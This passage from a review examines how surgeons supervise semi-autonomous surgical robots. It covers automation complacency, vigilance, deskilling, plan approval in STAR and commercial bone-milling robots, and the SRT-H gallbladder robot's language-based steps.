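Missed findings are a good test for complacency, because the machine then makes no suggestion that could mislead anyone. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the area was clear. The study was small, used a test set with an unusually high number of AI errors, and didn't measure how much the readers trusted the system, so complacency is a likely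 but unproven explanation.

If a robot marks risky proposals with a warning, such as a red border, a surgeon who gets used to the warnings may quickly approve any proposal without one. The warnings would then make the surgeon less likely to catch errors that the robot fails to flag.

### Loss of vigilance and the time to take over

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. It can fade even in someone who distrusts the machine, because watching is monotonous. People may also look in different places when they watch than when they operate. *Data-centric Design of Learning-based Surgical Gaze Perception Models in Multi-Task Simulation* (2026) found that, in simulated robotic surgery, models trained on where people looked while watching a task only partly predicted where people looked while performing it.

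In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a distracted person has to take control. They turned the surgeon's console of a da Vinci robot into a driving simulator and recruited 15 licensed drivers. While the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the participants kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded and the car gave up control. In the scenarios with a real emergency, a pedestrian had stepped into the road three seconds ahead of the car.

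The participants took 2.7 seconds on average to touch the controls in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one. That left them, on average, only a few tenths of a second to avoid the pedestrian. Faster reactions were not associated with fewer collisions, but in the last two of the four scenarios, participants who knew more about their surroundings collided less often. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than perceiving it.

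The experiment tested drivers, and the experimenters imposed the distraction, so it shows the effect of lost attention but not how quickly a surgeon's attention would drift. A surgeon who is already looking into the console with both hands on the controls should react sooner than the distracted drivers did.

Some surgical errors would still leave too little time for a person to react. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) tested a program designed to detect dangerous movements. Its warnings left an average of about 1.7 seconds to react during block moving and 0.06 seconds during suturing. A person who needs 2.7 seconds would be late in both tasks, so only an automatic stop could respond in time.

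An approval gate gives the surgeon more time to decide than supervised autonomy does, because the robot stands still while it waits. The surgeon can take as long as the patient's condition allows. Drivers need 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control when there is no emergency, according to earlier research that Levendovics and colleagues cite, and a gate can allow for even the longest of these times. Once the surgeon approves the plan and the robot moves, though, the surgeon has to react as quickly as any other supervisor.

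The robot can also take on more of the work while the person is distracted. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) had people drill a 3 cm hole into artificial bone and do mental arithmetic for 20 seconds while drilling. The participants drilled under full human control, full robot control, and a system that shared control according to their visual attention. The shared system performed best, according to Cho and colleagues' 2026 review of bone surgery and neurosurgery.

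### Loss of skill

A surgeon who approves actions instead of performing them gets less practice. If their ability to operate or judge anatomy declines as a result, which researchers call deskilling, they become worse at checking the robot's proposals and at taking over from it, however attentive they are.

The best data come from colonoscopy, where AI programs mark possible polyps on the screen, because there is no comparable evidence yet for surgical robots that propose actions. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did *without* AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a program. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done in the three months before the program arrived and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

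The study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop. A larger study in Norway reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

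| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly worse after the AI had gone.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear when people stop using the AI. They measured performance after the AI had been withdrawn, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it in their other procedures. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost no skill because they never relied on the AI, since it didn't change how many polyps they found. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss.

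The Polish situation is closer to what surgeons would face, because a hospital that buys a robot will probably keep using it. A surgeon who approved robotic sutures on most days would occasionally have to sew by hand, perhaps in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed. Hospitals could test qualified surgeons the same way.

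### What repeated approval does

In an ideal experiment, surgeons would approve the same operation divided into 5, 50 and 500 steps, and researchers would count the errors the surgeons missed. The available studies measure only parts of this.

In experiments with simulated surgical tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that a robot could make a simple horizontal incision with minimal supervision. On more complex tasks, closer human involvement improved performance but took longer. This is a reason to put gates at the difficult steps, where the surgeon's judgment helps, and leave them out of the easy ones.

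Repeated approval also removes some of the benefit of automation. In one study covered by *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a robot that automatically found and suctioned blood significantly reduced the surgeon's workload. In another, a camera that adjusted itself to the stage of the task cut the time by about 25%. Neither robot needed approval before each movement. If the camera had, the surgeon would have had to approve its movements instead of controlling them.

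Frequent prompts can cause problems besides delay. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI prompts lengthen the inspection phase of a colonoscopy by only 9 seconds but increase the removal of hyperplastic polyps by 39%. Removing these polyps doesn't prevent cancer, so the prompts led doctors to do unnecessary work. Some of the Norwegian endoscopists also found the program's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting.

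The effect on attention may get worse as the planner improves. In the Verona experiment, the person had to refuse almost a third of the proposals, so they had good reason to read each one. If only one proposal in 1,000 were bad, a person who approved 42 actions per session would see a bad one about once every 24 sessions. *The digital scalpel* describes the same problem in aviation, where operators who trust a system enough become less able to detect its errors.

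Fewer bad proposals would still usually mean fewer accidents. If the planner's error rate fell from 30% to 0.1%, the surgeon's catch rate could fall a long way before the patient was worse off. But a catch rate measured with an early, unreliable planner wouldn't apply to a later, more reliable one. The surgeon would also contribute less and less to safety but still have to answer every request.

### Showing the surgeon what to check

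A better display might help the surgeon catch more errors. Cho and colleagues' 2026 review describes what a surgeon needs to be able to check at each stage of the robot's work. When the robot locates the anatomy, the surgeon needs to know whether the scan lines up with the patient and where the alignment can be trusted. When it recommends an action, the surgeon needs its reasons and some idea of how reliable they are. Before and during a movement, the surgeon needs to see what the robot is about to do and be able to intervene quickly without disrupting the operation.

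The review also recommends connecting these stages so that, if the alignment gets worse, the system automatically lowers its confidence in the plan and adapts the robot's movements. Most of this is still only proposed. Cho and colleagues describe the work on explaining AI recommendations and their uncertainty as largely conceptual, with little of it built into current surgical robots.

In the Verona design, the surgeon approves `move(psm1, ring, red)` without seeing the path the robot will take. A preview would show it. Cho and colleagues suggest using a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and the patient's anatomy, to show the movement before the robot makes it. They also cite a system by Vörös and colleagues that displays the planned path of a spinal screw in augmented reality and lets the surgeon adjust it. Neither example includes a measurement of how many bad plans surgeons caught.

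Marking the live image can influence a surgeon's decisions before a cut. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, a program marked the anatomy while surgeons chose where to cut to remove part of the stomach. With the markings, they chose significantly fewer unsafe cutting lines and found an important artery much faster. The study was early-stage, and the program displayed anatomy, not a robot's planned actions. An overlay can also distract, as with the certified surgeons who recognised fewer injuries when markings were on the screen.

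Previewing the planned path over the live image might also help the surgeon notice errors where the tissue is visible. If the robot had misjudged the position of a vessel, the path would appear in the wrong place. In bone surgery, much of the relevant anatomy is hidden, so a misplaced path could look sensible.

### Reasons and uncertainty

Explanations have had mixed results. In Cho and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the explanation included a heat map showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. Participants trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when they saw the explanation, but their accuracy was 68.1% with it and 71% without it. With only 60 judgments in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the explanations clearly didn't solve the problem, and it is worrying that they increased trust without improving accuracy.

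One reason, according to Sánchez, is that programs often generate such explanations after the AI has reached its answer, and they only approximate what the AI did. They can make an answer more persuasive without making its errors easier to find.

The Verona planner's rules are a better source of explanations because they actually produce the proposal. But the rules can still be applied to wrong facts, so it may be most useful to display the fact behind the proposal. If the screen showed "yellow peg: empty" next to the camera picture, the surgeon could check it at a glance.

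Sánchez's reading of the medical trials supports this approach. AI markings on mammograms and colonoscopy images point to one spot, which the doctor can inspect with little effort. In a trial with 50 physicians, the AI instead gave advice on complex diagnoses, and checking it took nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez stresses that the trial didn't test whether the effort of checking explains this result.

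Displaying uncertainty could help the surgeon see where to check most carefully. Cho and colleagues cite a method by Geshvadi and colleagues, tested in a virtual tumour operation, that shows how confidence in the alignment varies across the surgical field. This is more informative than a single score for the whole scan, because an alignment can be good at one edge of a tumour and poor at the other. The explanations in the 2025 experiment also showed uncertainty, by displaying both "accept" and "reject" when the program couldn't rule out either verdict.

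*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability given to two decimal places may seem more certain than the data behind it. Displaying uncertainty also does not help the surgeon catch errors the program is confident about. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that robots show their intended action and fallback options along with their confidence, and that explanations be short enough to read in time.

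### Easier answers, or more careful ones

Besides the voice commands that the Verona group proposes, researchers have tried tooth clicks for surgeons whose hands are busy. In *NeuroClick* (2026), neurosurgeons controlled a microscope either by clicking their teeth, which an ear-worn device detected, or by asking an assistant. They felt more in control with the clicks, but asking was faster. The assistant in the experiment was experienced and always free, which participants said wasn't always the case in their normal work.

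A click may be too easy a way to approve a robot's proposal, because a surgeon can click without reading it. A spoken reply that repeats the action, such as "extract yellow", would require the surgeon to take in the proposal first. It would also take longer, and it has not been tested for approval gates. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes the general point that hands-free commands are most useful when they reduce effort without weakening the confirmation of high-risk actions.

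The surgeon could also decide on the next step before seeing the robot's proposal. Sánchez considers this the better way to use diagnostic AI, since the doctor then treats the machine's answer as one more piece of evidence. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who interpreted X-rays answered first and then saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The losses are far smaller than in the mammogram experiment. The tasks and participants differed too much to attribute this to the order of the steps, but the result makes the idea worth testing. It would suit a few critical decisions better than every grasp, because a surgeon who decided every grasp first would have to plan the whole operation as well as check the robot's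 plan.

The robot could also check whether the surgeon has looked. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024) tracked people's eyes while they judged alignments and found that those whose gaze rested on more points tended to make smaller errors. The robot could in principle reject an approval from a surgeon who hadn't looked at the instrument's tip, though looking at the right place doesn't guarantee understanding it.

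### Training with planted errors

General teaching about AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop bad advice from misleading doctors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received AI advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of its cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The course didn't eliminate the effect of bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it reduced that effect, because every participant had taken the course.

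Practice with the specific failures may work better. In the driving experiment on the da Vinci console, participants met both real and false alarms. Their awareness scores rose slightly from one scenario to the next and collisions became less frequent towards the end, but participants didn't take over any faster. A simulator that occasionally proposes a dangerous action would give surgeons similar practice. No one has yet measured how much this would improve their performance at an approval gate.

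Planted errors would also provide the missing catch rate, the share of bad proposals that surgeons refuse. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that developers report how often clinicians override a system, but a low override rate is hard to interpret. A surgeon who refuses 1% of proposals may have an excellent planner or may have stopped reading the proposals. If the simulator plants 100 bad proposals among thousands of good ones and the surgeon refuses 80 of the bad ones, the catch rate for errors of that kind is 80%.

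The conditions would need to be realistic, with a long session, few errors and the normal distractions of an operating room. Cho and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they believe the stakes are high, so even a good simulator might give the wrong figure. Planting errors during real operations would be possible only if the robot could not carry out any that the surgeon approved by mistake, and each one would still take the surgeon's attention away from the patient.

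## Can a surgeon approve a whole plan at once?

Approving a whole plan interrupts the surgeon less often than approving every action. But if the anatomy changes after approval, the robot may carry out a plan that the surgeon would no longer accept.

### A plan for joining bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known attempt at plan approval in soft tissue. It sews two cut ends of bowel together, a procedure called anastomosis. Surgeons in the United States perform well over a million anastomoses a year, and uneven stitches can let the join leak. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a version that works through small openings in the abdomen.

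STAR has two robot arms. One holds a motorised suturing tool, and the other holds a near-infrared camera and a 3D camera. Before the robot starts, a surgeon cuts the bowel, suspends the two ends with temporary stitches and attaches fluorescent markers to the corners of the tissue. The near-infrared camera can detect the markers through blood or a thin layer of tissue.

The operator then requests a plan. The bowel moves with every breath, so a neural network tracks the markers to detect a pause. During the pause, the 3D camera projects a striped pattern onto the tissue and reconstructs its surface. The program plans stitches 3 mm apart along the edge between the markers. It offers the operator two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.

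The program also checks whether the suturing tool would fit at each point. According to *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021), a preprint of the same study, the program places a virtual copy of the tool on the reconstructed surface and counts the surface points that would collide with the tool and those that would fit inside its jaw. If the number of colliding points is more than 80% of the number inside the jaw, the program warns the operator that the tool may hit the tissue or misplace the stitch. The operator can then ask for a new plan.

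Once the operator has approved a plan, the robot goes through the same routine for every stitch. It moves the tool to the planned point, drives the needle through, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread and pulls the stitch tight. The tool has to arrive while the bowel is still, so the program calculates when it should set off:

departure time = nT − d/v

Here T is the length of one breath, d is the distance to the tissue, v is the tool's average speed and n is the number of the first breath that leaves enough time. At 14 breaths a minute, T is about 4.3 seconds. If the tool is 20 mm away and moves at 10 mm per second, it has to start moving 2 seconds before the breath ends.

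After each stitch, the robot photographs the markers again and compares them with the picture it took when it began the plan. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, it advises the operator to request and approve a new plan. Otherwise it reports that the old plan is still usable. The limit is 3 mm because a larger shift would exceed half the width of the tool's jaw and put the next stitch in the wrong place.

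The robot compares each new picture with the first one so that it can detect small movements that add up. If the tissue slipped by half a millimetre per stitch, always in the same direction, comparing each picture with the one from the previous stitch would never show more than half a millimetre of movement. Measured against the first picture, the movement would be 3.5 mm after seven stitches, and the robot would ask for approval again.

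### Results in phantoms and pigs

Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on synthetic pieces of bowel, called phantoms. A motor moved each phantom to imitate breathing, and the experimenters deformed it three times during the sewing. STAR completed five joins. Four surgeons each made one join by ordinary keyhole surgery and one with a teleoperated da Vinci robot.

| Method | Extra attempts per stitch | Average time | Variation in stitch spacing |
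|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.17 | 55 minutes | 26% |
| Teleoperated da Vinci | 0.44 | 32 minutes | 41% |
| Manual keyhole surgery | 1.03 | 51 minutes | 45% |

STAR's stitches were the most evenly spaced, and it needed the fewest extra attempts. But the attempts aren't quite comparable, because the researchers counted corrections by the operator for STAR, and for the surgeons they counted each time someone inserted the needle and immediately pulled it back.

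The operator had to correct 20 of STAR's 118 stitches, and 12 of those 20 were at corners. The causes included small errors in the plan, errors in the tool's position and stitches that were too shallow. The average correction was 3.1 mm, about as large as the planned gap between stitches. The operator had already approved the plan in each case, so good execution depended on someone watching and stepping in.

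Planning and supervision took 19.7 minutes per join. Without them, STAR would have needed about 36 minutes, close to the time for the teleoperated robot. Approving a whole plan therefore didn't make human involvement quick, at least in this prototype. Part of the time went on moving the camera forward to measure the tissue and back to make room for the suturing tool.

The team then used STAR on four live pigs and had a surgeon operate on a fifth by hand. The operator had to correct 29 of the robot's 86 stitches, about one in three, and the surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the robot's extra corrections partly to differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue that didn't fit in the jaw, and bending of the tool where it passed through the abdominal wall. A surgeon reviewing a suture plan wouldn't necessarily see any of these problems.

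All five animals survived the planned week after surgery. The researchers then raised the pressure inside each join until it leaked or reached the test maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the maximum, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. The paper's average of 0.69 psi for STAR obscures this split, which makes the conclusion that STAR matched expert surgeons on leakage seem generous. However, four STAR animals and a single comparison are too few to show whether the robot is worse.

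The pig experiments also tested more than plan approval. To protect the animals, the team had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle. The researchers evidently didn't trust one approval to cover a series of stitches in living tissue. Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, describe STAR as a robot that "needs only human approval of the plan", but that description fits the phantom experiments better.

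Even so, this was an improvement on the group's earlier open operations, in which the operator had to monitor each part of every stitch and the robot completed only 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, still calls the experiment on four pigs the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance.

The Johns Hopkins group has since moved on to gallbladder surgery, using a robot trained on videos of surgeons. Axel Krieger, who leads the work, told Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that the robot had completed the clipping and cutting steps eight times in a row without human intervention. The tissue came from a butcher, and the group plans to test the robot on live animals next. This robot, which the magazine also calls STAR, announces each step, such as placing a clip on the artery, and the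 surgeon can confirm it or name a different one. It doesn't present a suture plan for approval.

### Robots already in hospitals

Plan approval is much better established in commercial robots, though these are still a small minority. Lee and colleagues searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots:

| Level of autonomy | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
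|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | – |

The three robots at level 3 propose a plan for the individual patient. TSolution One mills bone, ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, and iSR'obot Mona Lisa positions needles for prostate biopsies. All three were on the market by 2015.

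Surgeons also approve plans for some level-2 robots, such as AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon uses ultrasound and a camera inside the urinary tract to map the tissue to remove, and the robot then directs the jet. The surgeon approves the whole map in one decision, much as surgeons do for a whole cavity in bone.

A robot doesn't always carry out an approved plan alone. TMINI, another level-2 device, is a handheld robot for knee replacement that follows a plan made from a CT scan and compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

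### Milling and sawing bone

The division between what the surgeon approves and what the robot does is clearest in bone-milling robots. In March 2026, the FDA cleared CUVIS-joint, a knee-replacement robot made by the South Korean company Curexo, after comparing it with TSolution One. The published summary describes how both machines work (FDA, 2026).

Before the operation, software turns a CT scan into a 3D model of the knee. The surgeon chooses an implant from a library, sets its size, position and angle on the model, and approves this plan. The software then uses a control file, fixed in advance, to convert the plan into the movements of the arm, including each pass of the cutter.

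In the operating room, the surgeon touches a series of points on the exposed bone, and the software matches them to the 3D model. According to Yip and Das, ROBODOC, TSolution One's predecessor, originally relied on titanium pins that surgeons implanted in the leg before the scan. Touching the bone instead spares the patient the implantation.

While the robot mills, the surgeon watches and holds a control unit with a stop button that locks in when pressed. A tracking system checks whether the bones have moved relative to the robot's arm. TSolution One does this with a separate mechanical arm attached to each bone, and CUVIS-joint uses a camera to follow markers. If a bone moves, further markers on it let the system find the bone's position again, so the surgeon doesn't have to make a new plan.

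The surgeon's attention still matters because TSolution One can't tell one type of tissue from another, as Rivero-Moreno and colleagues point out. It makes its planned cuts whatever lies in the way. If a ligament slipped into the cutter's path, the approved plan wouldn't protect it, and someone would have to notice and press the button.

Surgeons can also change CUVIS-joint's plan during the operation, whereas TSolution One's plan is fixed beforehand. Changes help with gap balancing, which means adjusting the implant's position so that the space between the bones is right whether the knee is bent or straight. That space depends on ligament tension, which the surgeon can judge properly only during the operation, so even a plan for rigid bone can depend on a guess about the soft tissue around it.

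The recorded outcomes are encouraging but provide little evidence about approval. Curexo's literature review, part of the FDA summary, covers 22 clinical studies of the two machines. Four of these, with 656 patients in all, reported the angle between hip, knee and ankle after surgery, and the mean was within the accepted range of 3 degrees either way. A mean can hide large errors, because a leg 6 degrees off in one direction cancels out a leg 6 degrees off in the other. The manufacturer also reports an overall rate of adverse events below 1% and calls those due to the device rare. The summary has no figure for how often surgeons stopped the robot or abandoned its plan, which would be the nearest equivalent of STAR's correction rate.

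Yip and Das report that, in clinical trials, ROBODOC left a smoother cavity than surgeons working by hand and kept closer to the plan made before the operation. This is good evidence that the machine does what the surgeon approved, but it doesn't show whether the approved plan was right.

Some newer robots cut bone with a saw. In March 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Monogram Technologies' mBôs system for total knee replacement. The system's present owner, Zimmer Biomet (2026), calls this version semi-autonomous. In July 2025, surgeons in Ahmedabad, India, used a fully autonomous version on a patient for the first time. MedTech Dive reports that this operation was the first in a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up.

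Zimmer Biomet agreed to buy Monogram for $177 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*. In February 2026 the company said the autonomous version of the robot was still in clinical trials. According to MedTech Dive, it plans to launch the semi-autonomous version with its own implants in 2027 and the autonomous one in late 2027 or early 2028.

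The company describes the autonomous version as both "surgeon-guided" and "fully autonomous". In November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new category of technology. A robot that needs a surgeon's guidance would fall below level 5 (full autonomy). "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" is a marketing term and doesn't specify what the surgeon has to approve.

According to Innolitics, the cleared version's hardware includes a foot pedal and protective stops. If the saw runs only while the surgeon's foot is down, a surgeon who is startled or called away stops the robot by letting go, whereas with a stop button the robot continues until somebody acts. But a surgeon can keep the pedal down while looking elsewhere, so it doesn't ensure that the surgeon is paying attention.

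### Targets that move on their own

To plan a CyberKnife treatment, the surgeon marks the tumour and the surrounding structures on a scan, and a planning program looks for a set of beams that gives the tumour a high dose. After the surgeon approves the plan, tumour tracking keeps it usable while the patient breathes. Gumbs and colleagues describe this kind of autonomy as programmed rather than learned. That makes approval more meaningful, because the machine carries out a sequence that already existed when the surgeon approved it.

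ARTAS iX handles movement similarly. Its software tracks each hair follicle, adjusts for movements of the patient's head and lines up the tool at a suitable angle. Approving each follicle separately would be tedious because there are so many similar ones, and a mistake with one is usually minor. How much one approval should cover probably depends as much on the harm a single wrong action could cause as on the stability of the tissue.

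The biopsy robot Mona Lisa proposes a set of targets in the prostate, which the surgeon can change. It then automatically positions a guide and a stopper for the needle. Lee and colleagues report that all three level-3 robots had clinical data, but they only counted the data and didn't compare the results.

### How an approval goes out of date

A tracker solves the problem of movement for bone because bone keeps its shape. Any movement of a rigid object consists of a rotation, R, and a shift, t. If the surgeon approved a cut through the point p, then after the leg has moved, the cut should pass through:

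p′ = Rp + t

R and t are the same for every point on the bone. A tracker fixed to the bone measures both, so the software can move the entire plan with the leg and keep the cut at the place on the bone that the surgeon approved.

No single rotation R and translation t can describe how bowel moves, because each part can stretch, twist or sag differently. STAR's markers show where the corners have moved but give much less information about the tissue between them. If the middle sagged by 4 mm while the corners stayed still, no marker would be out of place and the plan would pass the check as still usable. The operator would have to notice the sag on the screen, which showed only a two-dimensional picture.

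Tracking can't correct a plan that was in the wrong place from the start. Yip and Das seem too optimistic when they write that surgeons can match plans to rigid bone "without fail and without loss of accuracy". If the scan is 2 mm out of line with the patient, the tracker will keep every cut 2 mm out of line. Cho and colleagues' experiment with pelvic X-rays suggests that the person approving the plan may well miss the error. A tracker that slips on the bone would cause a similar problem during the operation.

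Holding the patient still is an alternative to tracking. In brain surgery, a rigid frame can fix the skull in place. Yip and Das describe NeuroMate, a robot that can locate the head by ultrasound instead of using a frame. This was less accurate, but the error was still under 2 mm. Neither method prevents the brain from shifting inside the skull.

For soft tissue, the remaining option is to ask the surgeon to approve new plans during the operation, which adds time. In the pigs, STAR made an average of three plans per join, which took 8.5 minutes in total. With 21 or 22 stitches per animal, each plan covered about seven. At the same speed, making a new plan before every stitch would have taken about an hour, roughly as long as the whole procedure. But the team had deliberately reduced the number of replanning steps, so the seven-stitch average doesn't show how long a plan remains valid in living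 bowel.

Fewer plans also mean fewer decisions for the surgeon. STAR divides each stitch into four steps: approaching, driving the needle, waiting for the assistant and tightening. Approving each step separately would have meant more than 80 requests per animal. But a surgeon who approves seven stitches at once has to predict how the tissue will behave while the robot pulls on it, and a mistake in the plan can affect all seven.

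STAR's corrections suggest that even a valid plan isn't enough in soft tissue. Many stitches needed adjusting because of problems such as a bent tool or swollen tissue, not because the plan was outdated. Saeidi and colleagues want to add a sensor that confirms that both layers of bowel are inside the jaw before the needle fires. The sensor would take over one of the operator's checks without requiring another approval from the surgeon.

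An approval could reasonably last until the next event that might make it wrong. In a knee replacement, the surgeon could approve the implant's final position only after testing the ligaments. When stitching bowel, the surgeon could approve a few stitches at a time along a straight edge but only one at a corner. The ear-drilling robot already follows this rule by pausing for a new scan before it passes the facial nerve.

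The table below starts with the smallest approvals and ends with the largest.

| System | What one approval covers | If the anatomy moves |
|---|---|---|
| Verona planner | One action, such as a grasp | The sensors supply new facts before the next proposal |
| STAR in pigs | A suture plan, with separate approval for each firing of the needle | The robot advises a new plan if a marker moves more than 3 mm |
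| Hu's brain-surgery robot | One path for the suction tool | The robot scans the cavity again after each pass |
| STAR in phantoms | A series of stitches | The robot advises a new plan if a marker moves more than 3 mm |
| Ear-drilling robot | One stage of the tunnel | The team takes a new scan before the drill passes the nerve |
| Mona Lisa | A set of biopsy targets | Lee and colleagues list no tracking feature |
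| AquaBeam | A map of the prostate tissue to remove | Lee and colleagues list no tracking feature |
| ARTAS iX | A plan for harvesting hair follicles | The software adjusts for the patient's movement |
| TSolution One | All the milling for a knee implant | The system tracks the bones and finds their position again |
| CUVIS-joint | All the milling for a knee implant, which the surgeon can revise during the operation | The system tracks the bones and finds their position again |
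| CyberKnife | All the beams in a treatment plan | The machine follows the tumour |

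## Can the robot ask only when it needs to?

A robot can also act by default and ask for help, or return control, only in certain situations. STAR does a simple version of this when it recommends a new plan because a marker has moved. It can do this because it has an explicit plan to compare with the tissue. Many newer surgical robots have no such plan. Instead, a neural network learns to turn camera images into movements by imitating recorded demonstrations.

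A robot controlled by a network that learned from demonstrations is hard to approve or supervise because the network has no written rules and produces a movement for any image, including one unlike anything in its training. A symbolic planner has written preconditions that a person can inspect, and it proposes no action if none of them hold. Designers who use a learned network have to add a way for people to follow what the robot is doing and a condition that makes it stop.

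### A robot that describes its next step

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot mentioned earlier, which puts its steps into words. The robot clips and cuts the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood.

SRT-H uses two networks, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. Every three seconds, the high-level network processes the five latest endoscope images and selects an instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube". The low-level network uses that instruction and images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of movement.

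The high-level network also checks for mistakes. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), it produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction and a flag that shows whether a correction is needed. The low-level network receives the corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", if the flag is on, and the task instruction otherwise.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since published the training data in *ImitateCholec*. The data consist of more than 18,000 short recordings from 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, controlled the robot. In about 5,200 recordings, they started with the instruments in a bad position, as if something had gone wrong, and showed the robot how to recover.

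The procedure has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right. After each clip or cut, the arm returns to its starting position so a person can load another clip or change the tool.

The robot completed all 17 tasks in each of its eight successful runs, on gallbladders that weren't in the training data. People helped only by loading clips and changing tools. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself six times per procedure on average. In a preliminary comparison, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother than an expert surgeon's, but the robot took about 41% longer.

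Eight successes in a row don't establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. The organs also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

People had also done some of the hardest work beforehand. Hansen and colleagues dissected each training organ until both tubes were clearly visible, and used a third robot arm to hold it in place. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched abnormally, so the robot never practised on the anatomy where a surgeon's judgment would probably matter most.

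### What could the surgeon approve?

SRT-H gives its instructions in words, so a person could approve them, although nobody had to in the experiment. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left". Nobody needed to correct the robot during the eight test procedures, so they don't show how well spoken correction works.

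If the surgeon had to approve every output of the high-level network, they would get 20 requests a minute. Approving only the tasks would take 17 answers per gallbladder, plus about six more for self-corrections. It might be more practical to approve only the two cuts, which can't be undone. The robot already stops before each cut while a person swaps the clip applier for scissors, so asking then would add little delay.

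The wording could still mislead the surgeon. An instruction to cut "the left tube" gives the tube's position in the image but not whether it is the duct or the artery. Hansen and colleagues note that the left tube is typically the duct and the right one the artery. The surgeon has to check that this is true for the particular patient before approving the instruction.

The instruction also predicts the movement only roughly. It influences the movement, because the low-level network receives it as an input, but that network can still carry it out badly. In one recording on the project page, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the high-level network had to correct it. A surgeon could have approved the right instruction and then watched the robot start the wrong movement. With six corrections over 17 tasks, such deviations seem to be fairly common. The corrections are even less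 precise than the original instructions, because "closer to me" gives no distance.

On the test tissues, the high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. It could still complete every procedure because it issues a new instruction three seconds later, which can replace a wrong one if the scissors haven't already closed.

A wrong instruction can make a learned robot fail much more often. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, which includes an experiment on live rabbits, the network that moves the instruments also receives the current phase of the operation: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix and closed its instrument at the right place in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but in only 25% when another program estimated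 the phase from video.

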